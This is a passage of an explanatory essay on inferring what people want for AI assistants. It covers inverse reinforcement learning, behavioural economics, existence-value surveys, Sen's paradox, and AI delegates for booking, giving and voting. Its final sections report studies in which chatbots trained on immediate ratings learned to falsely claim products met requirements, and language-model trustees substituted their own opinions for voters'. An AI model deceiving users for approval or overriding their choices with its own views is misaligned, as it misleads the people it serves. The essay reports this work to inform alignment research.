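| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method that scored 2.6% was the best at predicting what the simulated people would do. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the perfect planners' actions, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-perfect start. It found a combination of planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour well but was almost useless for helping anyone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

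Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases improves results somewhat, but that using a neural network as the planner worsens them by more. When the simulated people planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87%. However, the exact program did very badly with some of the noisy simulated people and averaged only 72% over all of them. By their own figures, the flexible methods were better overall.

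Either version is hard to apply to real people. We can be confident of what people want in some tasks, such as driving, where they don't want to crash. But we may learn little from their driving mistakes about the mistakes they make when choosing a pension. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When the model of a person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of how people choose, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Building one would require answering many of the main questions in psychology. The practical question is how much harm a small error in the model does.

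Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a person's choice probabilities can be arbitrarily close to those predicted by the system's model of that person in every situation, while the inferred rewards are badly wrong. Their proof uses a hypothetical person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions the system happens to observe. For example, a driver might be fond of turning the wheel by exactly 31.4 degrees, and the system might see only that turn.

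Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and they also prove a more encouraging result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde{\theta}-\theta^{*}\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ\* are the numbers that define the person's true rewards, and θ̃ are the system's estimates of them. D is the average difference between the person's choice probabilities and the model's, and c depends on how sharply choices distinguish one set of rewards from another. Halving D halves the limit on the expected squared error.

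This limit requires, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition, and warn that relying on the limit there could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

They also collected data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the players were trying to land, but its estimate improved as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. The improvement is encouraging, though the system only had to infer the position of a landing pad.

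Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. By that measure, a reward function that gives tea 0.01 and coffee 0 is very close to one that gives tea 0 and coffee 0.01, which reverses the ranking, but far from one that gives tea 100 and coffee 0, which preserves it. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and conclude that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

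Both findings can be true because Hong and colleagues limit the average error for people who meet a condition, while Skalse and Abate ask when a model can guarantee a small error whatever the person's rewards are. But developers can't easily check whether real people meet the condition, since they would have to know how people's choices depend on their rewards.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming the noisy-choice rule did far more damage than the differences between the biases. In one case, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. A system that uses the noisy-choice rule infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

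A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases, this kind of error makes the robot infer the opposite of what the person wants.

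### When the model is right but the rewards remain uncertain

Even a perfect model of how someone chooses may not be enough to help them. Take the gym-goer who discounts the future hyperbolically, with k at 1, and compare two sets of rewards:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoying the results | 30 | 30 |
| Joining, then going home without exercising | 0 for going home | −30 for going home |
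| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |

With the second set, signing up is a pleasure, perhaps because of a generous welcome gift, but being at the gym is miserable and so is walking out. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at

$$14-\frac{46}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

which is the same as with the first set. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −46 + 30/2, or −31, and going home is worth −30. Exercising is therefore worse than going home by 1, again as with the first set. An observer who knew exactly how this person discounts the future would still see the same behaviour in both cases.

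But suppose an assistant is meant to do what is best for the person, without discounting. With the first set, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30, or 13, so the assistant should encourage it. With the second, it is worth −2, so the assistant should advise against joining.

Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, as long as the person and the assistant differ in how much they discount the next step. We could reasonably dismiss the second set because few people enjoy signing up for a gym that much, but we would be relying on what we know about people in general, not on this person's choices.

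### Whether there is an inner rational agent

Economists face a similar problem when they use choices to decide whether a policy benefits people. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks two options only when a person's choices between them never conflict. If a man chooses an early night when asked at breakfast but television at midnight, the criterion ranks neither above the other. Economists then don't have to guess which choice shows what he really wants, but they also get no ranking in many of the cases where people most need help.

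To say more, economists have to set some choices aside as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. We treat this as a mistake rather than a wish to be hit because we have evidence about what the visitors knew and where they looked, and because we assume people want to avoid being run over.

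The criterion also assumes that consistent choices are rational. If a woman always orders tea, it counts tea as better for her than coffee, which is right if she is rational and wrong if she is anti-rational. A more realistic case is a man who smokes at every opportunity. The criterion counts smoking as better for him unless somebody can show that his choices are mistakes.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that economists who try to remove errors from people's choices treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They doubt that such an agent exists. A cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front could be perfectly attentive and reason flawlessly, yet still want the cake more when it is in front of him. If so, removing his errors won't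 reveal whether he prefers cake or fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann look for a reward function that matches our considered judgements about a person's mistakes. If Infante and colleagues are right, such a function may not always exist. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite some evidence for this, a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about lotteries, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

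The objection is strong in the cafeteria example but much weaker in the example of a visitor crossing a London street. We can say that the visitor looked the wrong way by mistake if we know that she wanted to cross safely, without supposing that she has a complete and consistent ranking of everything else. An assistant could therefore correct many ill-informed choices without settling whether people have an inner rational agent. It could not use the same method to decide between cake and fruit, or between what a man wants at breakfast and what he wants at midnight.

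### Whether asking people helps

A system could ask people which of their choices were mistakes. This doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because answering a question is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person might say the opposite of what they mean. But if we assume that people mostly mean what they say, we can learn things from their words that their choices don't show, such as that a smoker wishes he didn't smoke.

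In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, though, an AI agent matched slightly more of a person's later choices when it had 13 past choices (74%) than when it had written instructions (71%). Two past choices could be as useful as the instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs. With two choices from easy pairs, in which one lottery was clearly better, the agent matched 68%.

The results differed greatly between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one of the two agents to choose on their behalf, 56% picked the better one, excluding ties. That is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

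Some of the lottery pairs tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

$$u(30)>0.8\,u(40)$$

Dividing both sides by 4 gives

$$0.25\,u(30)>0.2\,u(40)$$

so a person who maximised expected utility would take the 25% chance of $30. No utility function fits both of this person's choices.

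About three-quarters of the people in the experiment showed at least one pattern of this general kind. For those who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. For each additional pattern a person showed, the match was 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent with the instructions, but only 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more complicated preferences find them harder to describe.

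The experiment measured how well an agent predicted a person's choices, not whether those choices were good for the person. An agent that copied someone's Allais pattern therefore got full marks whether the pattern was a mistake or a considered attitude to risk. In one of the easy pairs in each round, one lottery was better than the other on any reasonable view. If someone misread the screen and picked the worse lottery, an agent that picked the better one for them would have lost a point.

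This also complicates the comparison between instructions and choices. The agents' choices could determine people's bonus payments, so people had a reason to describe how they wanted an agent to choose, which may differ from how they chose themselves. Someone who noticed they had been too cautious might have told the agent to be bolder, and the study would have counted any resulting difference against the instructions.

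Instructions written by a language model did better, but the model based them on the person's choices, so the instructions would have reproduced the person's mistakes too. To find out how much of the gap came from people correcting themselves, researchers could show people the lotteries on which the two agents disagreed and ask which choice they would stand by.

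## Finding out and combining preferences about distant matters

A person who disagrees with an AI agent about a lottery can look at it again and say which choice they stand by. The woman in Oslo can't check what she wants for her beetle in this way. Her everyday choices, such as which bread to buy or which film to watch, don't depend on whether she cares about an island species. She may give to a conservation scheme once a year, but she could be doing so because she cares about the beetle, likes the friend who collects the money or enjoys feeling generous.

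The woman also won't learn of her mistake from experience, whereas the traveller who expected a free hotel room learns the truth that night at the airport. If the conservation scheme wipes out the beetle, she can go on feeling pleased with her donation and give again next year. A hindsight rating from her wouldn't help unless somebody first told her what had happened on the island. Remote preferences are therefore especially likely to be ill-informed and to stay that way.

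### Surveys of existence value

Environmental economists faced this problem when they tried to put a price on damage to places that most people never visit. Existence value is what a person would pay for something to continue to exist, apart from any use they make of it. It isn't bought and sold, so economists ask people about it in contingent valuation surveys. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, these surveys set up a hypothetical market or referendum and typically ask how much people would pay for a good through higher prices or taxes. Researchers have used them to value cleaner air at the Grand Canyon.

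In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to use a contingent valuation survey to calculate the damages, and hired a research group to investigate the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested whether people would pay more to prevent more harm. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the choice of topics.

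Researchers stopped about 1,200 shoppers at two malls in Georgia and asked how much their households would pay to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating birds were dying. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000, and others 200,000.

| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
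| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

These figures leave out 29% of the answers, including protests against having to pay, refusals to name a sum and some very large amounts. The remaining answers varied so much that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Going by the standard deviations, people might have been willing to pay anywhere from about $21 less to about $37 more for the largest number of birds than for the smallest. But somebody who valued every bird equally would have paid a hundred times as much for the largest number as for the smallest.

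People can reasonably care about birds without valuing each one equally. One shopper might want the species to survive and think it will do so with or without the nets. Another might want to give a decent sum to a good cause, and $25 is a decent sum however many birds there are. It would be a mistake to treat either answer as a price for birds. A system that took $80 as the value of 2,000 birds and multiplied by a hundred would value 200,000 birds at $8,000, when other shoppers valued that many at $88.

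Desvousges and colleagues list what economists must assume to treat such survey answers as measures of welfare. People must already have well-defined preferences about the thing being valued, neither the accident nor the questionnaire can have changed those preferences, and people must be willing to pay in a real choice what they say they would pay. A shopper who first thought about oil ponds ten minutes before answering may not have had a preference for the survey to measure.

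People may also say they would pay more than they really would, which is called hypothetical bias. In a foreword to the 2010 edition, Boyle describes two early studies that compared what people said they would pay with actual cash sales. One used deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin and found biases of 25%, 33% and zero in three experiments. The other used strawberries and found no significant difference. But hunters know what a day's hunting is worth to them, and most people have bought strawberries. Boyle accepts that these studies can't show how accurate people are about things they don't use.

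Existence value is also hard to test with real payments. If enough other people pay to save the beetle, it will survive whether or not the woman in Oslo contributes, so she might care about it and still keep her money. Her donation could then understate her preference, while a survey answer overstates it.

Defenders of the surveys blame many of the bad results on careless design, and say that answers to well-designed surveys do vary with scope, meaning the amount of the good on offer. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson draws on opinion research and other valuation studies to argue that insensitivity to scope is unlikely to be typical. For *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) surveyed a national sample of American households about paying to prevent another spill like the Alaskan one.

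The lack of a national sample is a weak objection to the bird study, because the researchers assigned the three versions to the Georgia shoppers at random and only needed to compare the answers. A better objection is that the shoppers filled in a short form by themselves about something unfamiliar. A longer explanation might have produced answers that rose with the number of birds. It would also have informed people, so their answers would have shown what they wanted after the explanation rather than before it, which is an advantage if we are looking for informed preferences. Still, responding to scope is a low standard, because people who offered $30 for 2,000 birds and $40 for 200,000 would meet it in a large enough survey.

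### Two readers and one book

Even if we knew everyone's remote preferences, combining them would be hard, because many are about how other people live. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of a majority that wants your walls to be white, or wants you to sleep on your back. He thinks society should leave these matters to you. He shows that even a very weak guarantee of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one outcome to another if everyone does.

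His example involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude disapproves of the book and Lewd enjoys such things. There are three possible outcomes:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

*Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, explains the odd second choices. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would rather corrupt Prude with it. Prude would hate to read it, but he thinks it would do less harm if he read it than if Lewd did.

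The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Compare Prude reading the book with nobody reading it. The only difference is what Prude reads, so Prude should decide, and he prefers that nobody reads it.
2. Compare Lewd reading the book with nobody reading it. The only difference is what Lewd reads, so Lewd should decide, and he prefers to read it.
3. Compare Prude reading it with Lewd reading it. Both men prefer that Prude reads it, so by the Pareto principle society should prefer this too.

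Nobody reading is therefore better than Prude reading, which is better than Lewd reading, which is better than nobody reading. Whichever outcome occurs, society prefers another. An assistant in charge of the book would give it to Lewd, take it away because both men would rather Prude had it, let Prude refuse it, and then give it to Lewd again.

Adding up scores would stop the assistant from cycling between the options, but it would take away Prude's freedom to choose. Suppose each man gives his first choice 2 points, his second 1 and his third 0. Prude reading gets 3 points, nobody reading gets 2 and Lewd reading gets 1. The assistant will make Prude read a book he would rather not read, partly because Lewd wants to corrupt him.

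*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes the paradox as an inconsistency between three conditions: people may have any preferences at all, they are free to decide certain matters for themselves, and unanimous preferences prevail. One standard solution is to restrict the first condition. If the assistant ignores what each man wants the other to read, it will give the book to Lewd and not to Prude. That protects both men's freedom, but both would have preferred that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

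A liberal can reply that the two men are free to make a deal. If Prude promises to read the book so that Lewd won't, nobody has forced him, which is different from an assistant imposing the book on him because that outcome scored the most points. This seems right, although Lewd would have to trust Prude to keep his promise.

### Which preferences about other people should count

According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that treating people with equal respect means counting only their personal preferences, because counting external ones as well leads to double counting.

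Suppose a clinic has one course of treatment and two patients, Sam and Tess, who each want it with a strength of 10. Two neighbours are fond of Sam and want him to have it, with a strength of 3 each.

| | Sam gets it | Tess gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' own preferences | 10 | 10 |
| Neighbours' preferences | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 10 |

Sam's treatment counts once because he wants it and again because his neighbours want it for him. This seems unfair to Tess, who wants the treatment just as much and loses it because she is less popular. It seems unfair even though one could object that this isn't double counting, since the neighbours' preferences are their own and each enters the sum once.

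Dworkin's external preferences are not the same as remote preferences. If I want my neighbour to stop drumming at two in the morning, my preference is about what he does, but it isn't remote, because the drumming keeps me awake. The woman in Oslo's preference is about the survival of a beetle, which isn't something another person does or gets, so the rule doesn't cover it.

The rule also fails to exclude some prejudiced preferences. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones as a separate problem. For example, a man may want a seat in an empty railway carriage only because he dislikes the foreigners in the full one. His preference appears personal because it is about where he sits.

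Harsanyi, who distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones, proposed a narrower exclusion in the same chapter. He kept preferences that come from goodwill and left out antisocial ones, such as those from sadism, envy or malice. If antisocial preferences counted, and a thousand spectators each gained 1 unit of satisfaction from a man's humiliation while he lost 500, the sum would favour humiliating him. Harsanyi thought that our concern for other people's preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of sadism.

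It is hard to tell which preferences are antisocial. A woman who wants a burglar in prison may want revenge, or she may want to protect the next household. A worker who wants his colleague's bonus cut may be envious, or he may have noticed that she didn't earn it. In each case, either motive could lead to the same choice, so a system would need information about motives as well as choices. Excluding antisocial preferences also doesn't follow from a preference theory of welfare. If satisfying people's preferences benefits them, the spectators benefit, and Harsanyi's rule is a moral judgement that this benefit shouldn't count.

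Excluding malice also does nothing about people who interfere with good intentions. Prude may sincerely want to save Lewd from a corrupting book.

Contributors to online alignment forums have discussed a related problem with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better. In one version, a delegate for each person negotiates over what the AI will do. One contributor objected that this would reward hatred. If Steve wants everyone else punished but will drop the demand in exchange for extra resources, then the worse the punishment he wants, the more the other delegates will give him. Another contributor replied that such threats would stop working if there were a limit to how bad a delegate could rate any outcome, but the two disagreed about whether the threatened outcomes would come close to that limit.

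The first contributor suggests that the AI should count a preference about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of counting it. This rule excludes Steve's wish to punish people, because it doesn't express concern for them and they wouldn't approve of counting it. It keeps your wish for the stranger on the train to recover.

It is less clear how the rule treats Prude's preference. If he thinks the book would harm Lewd, his wish to keep it from Lewd expresses concern for Lewd's well-being, at least as Prude understands it. A fanatic who believed that punishment saves souls could say the same about torturing heretics. So someone has to decide what is actually good for people before the AI can apply the rule. The other condition causes trouble when neighbours want a burglar arrested, because he wouldn't approve of counting their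 wish, though they could perhaps get the same result by asking for their own safety. Like Dworkin's rule, this one also doesn't cover preferences about beetles.

### Purchases with effects the user never mentions

An AI agent that spends a user's money can affect third parties even if the user has said nothing about them. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated booking service. A user asks enthusiastically for something to do in a city, without mentioning animals, and the agent searches six to eight options and buys tickets. At least one option exploits animals and at least one doesn't. In Seville, for example, the user wants an authentic local spectacle, and the agent's seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a rooftop tour of the cathedral.

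The benchmark has 13 such scenarios, among them elephant rides, greyhound racing and dolphin shows. Each scenario has four versions, which vary the prices, the ratings or the order of the options so that a low price or a high rating couldn't explain the results. Each of the ten AI models completed three runs of every version, for 156 runs per model. A model's score is the share of runs in which it bought a harmless option or refused to buy anything.

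An agent that chose at random would score 65%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.7%, and the other nine models did significantly worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored lowest, at 19%.

The low scores suggest that effects on animals seldom outweighed a good match when nobody had mentioned them. They don't show that most of these models prefer to harm animals. The researchers deliberately wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the request, so an agent that only tried to match it would score far below 65%. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that a human travel agent might book the bullfight too, and plan to use interviews with travel agents for comparison.

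The researchers then changed the agent's background instructions so that it worked for a travel company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places, rather than for a neutral booking service. The instructions didn't say which options to avoid. Scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points (48 on average), and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models could evidently recognise the harmful options when they had a reason to look for them, though part of the gain may just reflect how well newer models follow instructions.

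This solution follows the company's preferences rather than the user's. The benchmark doesn't specify what the user thinks about bulls, so we can't tell whether she wanted a booking at the bullfight or would have been horrified by it. Her past holidays might not tell us either. Brazilek and colleagues cite research showing that tourists say in surveys that they care about animal welfare and then visit attractions that harm animals. That could be hypocrisy, but it could also be ignorance, since a tourist who rides an elephant may never learn how its owners trained it.

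The agents were also inconsistent. The average score across the ten models was 83% when the harmful option was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. It was 45% for elephant rides in Thailand and 2% for camel rides in Morocco. Scores tended to be higher when more of the public discussion of an activity was about animal welfare (rank correlation 0.58). This is weak evidence because there were only 13 scenarios, but if the pattern holds, an agent's concern for distant effects may depend more on publicity than on how the animals live.

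### AI delegates for giving and voting

Giving to charity usually expresses a remote preference, because most donors never meet the people they help. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest didn't discuss it with anyone.

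People rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, but its advice made no significant difference to how much they donated. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The results are consistent with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising them by about £1.

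The AI didn't control the money. When it suggested a donation during a conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the £97, it allocated everything to charity all 20 times. An agent with permission to donate might therefore give very different amounts depending on whether it had talked to its user first. But talking may not reveal what the user would want if informed, since the AI affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

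In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an AI helped groups decide how to divide money among charities, with causes ranging from eye care in India to rainforest protection. The participants made the final decisions, and the experimenters paid out real donations based partly on how closely the members of each group agreed.

Research on voting has gone further towards delegation, at least in simulation. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) describes six language models trained on Brazilian volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals. The models tended to predict a citizen's preferences better than a rule based on party lines. Adding their predictions to a random sample of citizens also gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted.

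*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares AI-generated votes with the votes people reported, person by person and by group. A model can predict a group's result correctly and still get many individual votes wrong. If 100 people split evenly between two candidates and the model gets 20 wrong on each side, it will predict a tie but misrepresent 40 people. Neither comparison tests whether people's votes were well informed, and a voter may never find out what a policy did to the people it affected.

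Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, borrow a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the person would, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be in the person's interests. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters and had four language models vote for them in both roles. As trustees, the models estimated how a yes or a no would affect each voter over different periods. In the simpler version, the value of each vote was

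$$U=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

where α is the weight on short-term effects. Suppose a yes to some policy scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while a no scores 60 and 50. With α at 0.8, yes gets 46 and no gets 58, so the trustee votes no. With α at 0.2, yes gets 64 and no gets 52, so it votes yes.

Weighting the long term heavily brought votes closer to expert opinion where experts largely agree. The models voted to restrict carbon emissions on behalf of about 75% of voters when acting as delegates and nearly all of them when acting as trustees. But on contested questions, acting as trustees moved the models' votes towards their own opinions. Claude Sonnet's vote matched its own default answer for 57% of voters as a delegate and 72% as a trustee, while GPT-4o's matched for 63% and 83%. Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose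 from 59% as delegates to 92% as trustees.

The models' own opinions agreed with the experts on every question where there was a consensus, so these results make it hard to credit the trustees with better judgement, even on carbon emissions. The trustees may have worked out what was good for each voter, or they may have substituted their own views in both cases and the experts happened to share some of them.

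The trustee also doesn't obviously take remote preferences into account. It estimates what a policy will do for the voter, and some of the prompts included instructions to consider effects on the voter's finances, social life and career. A man who supports foreign aid for the sake of people he will never meet gets little or nothing from it on those measures. A trustee might therefore vote against the aid in his interest, even though a delegate would vote for it on his behalf.

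*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) doubts that AI proxies would preserve democracy's ability to reach good decisions, and asks what they would mean for the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if one language model that is right 60% of the time casts all 101 votes the same way, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. A model that accurately copied each user's judgments would avoid this problem, but it would also copy any false beliefs they had about distant places.

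## What happens when a model is trained on immediate approval

A person's false beliefs can also come from the AI system advising them. Suppose an assistant falsely tells the traveller that the airline will pay for a hotel during a long layover. The traveller is delighted, books the flight, and gives the assistant a thumbs-up before leaving home. If developers train the assistant on ratings like this one, it will learn to make more false promises.

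*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that this is a general problem with RLHF. Advice mostly benefits people through what they do with it later, so anyone who rates it at the end of a conversation has to predict the outcome. The advice itself influences that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by improving the outcome or by making the person expect a better one. The rating doesn't show which happened, so training rewards both.

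### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility in the period after the conversation, when the user acts on the advice. They then define two estimates of it:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\left[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\right]$$

Here s is the state of the world when the conversation ends, such as which features each television in a shop really has, and z is the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the utility the user can expect given s and z. Foresight value averages this utility over b, the user's beliefs about the world after the conversation. Hindsight value averages it over w, the predictions of a separate world model, a program that estimates what is true and what will happen.

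Both formulas contain z because the conversation affects which television the user buys. But only foresight value also uses the user's beliefs to estimate how good that television will be.

In one of the paper's examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did. Score the shopper 0 for leaving, 1 for buying the cheapest suitable television and −1 for buying an unsuitable one. If she believes what she hears, the values are:

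| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Two have 8K | Buys the cheaper of the two | 1 | −1 |

Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, a rater will prefer the false answer with a probability of about 0.73 when judging by foresight value, but only 0.27 when judging by hindsight value. A reward model fitted to the immediate judgements will therefore score the false answer one point above the true one, while a model fitted to the later judgements will score it one point below.

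Developers can't easily let users buy the wrong televisions and then collect their feedback, so Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation. A world model predicts what the user will do and the outcome, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the conversation. They argue that the world model needn't be very accurate, because the chatbot can't influence its prediction of how good a purchase will be as long as it makes that prediction without seeing the conversation.

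This removes the reward for misleading the shopper, but the chatbot could still learn to give bad advice if the world model is wrong. If the world model wrongly predicted that one brand of television never breaks, the chatbot would learn to steer people towards that brand.

### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see this information, which sometimes left a feature unspecified. The customer had to ask about the features, and sometimes about the price too. Every customer had an essential requirement, and some also wanted to pay as little as possible.

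A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and picked the shop that had served it better. For immediate feedback, it based this choice on the conversations alone. For partial hindsight, it first received some information about what followed, such as whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

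They scored each purchase by a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. For a shopper who needs 8K, one set of televisions in the paper works out like this:

| Television | Price | 8K resolution | Score if she buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
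| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it turns out to lack 8K |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the simulated shopper bought it. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

The table below gives average results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

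| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers gave the chatbot trained on immediate feedback almost perfect ratings, but they would have been much better off leaving without buying anything. The last row supports the claim that a crude world model is good enough, at least for this task. A different training method, which uses the comparisons directly without a separate reward model, gave utilities of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. For restaurants and courses, training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

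The effects also extended slightly beyond the training tasks. Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 on a set of hallucination tests before this training. After training on shopping alone, it scored 0.50 with hindsight feedback and 0.43 with immediate feedback.

All of this depends on whether a language model rates shops as people would. To check, Liang and colleagues showed ten of the scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement were 80%, all ten would still match about one time in nine.

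### Ratings before and after 200 people learned the outcome

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about the features or prices of three products, and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

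| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The difference of 0.05 between the immediate ratings could easily be due to chance. People could not tell which chatbot was serving them badly until they found out what they had bought. Then the RLHF chatbot's average rating fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed.

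People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight high immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the researchers found no significant correlation between immediate ratings and purchase quality for the RLHF chatbot. It seems that training on immediate ratings can make them less informative, which is a problem for developers who want to use them to evaluate the trained model.

But nobody in the study spent their own money or wanted an 8K television; the researchers assigned that requirement. The models had generated their answers beforehand, and the task took about five minutes. The 200 participants shared just ten scenarios, so the study is better evidence of how people react to these conversations than of how often a chatbot would produce them.

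### What hindsight leaves out

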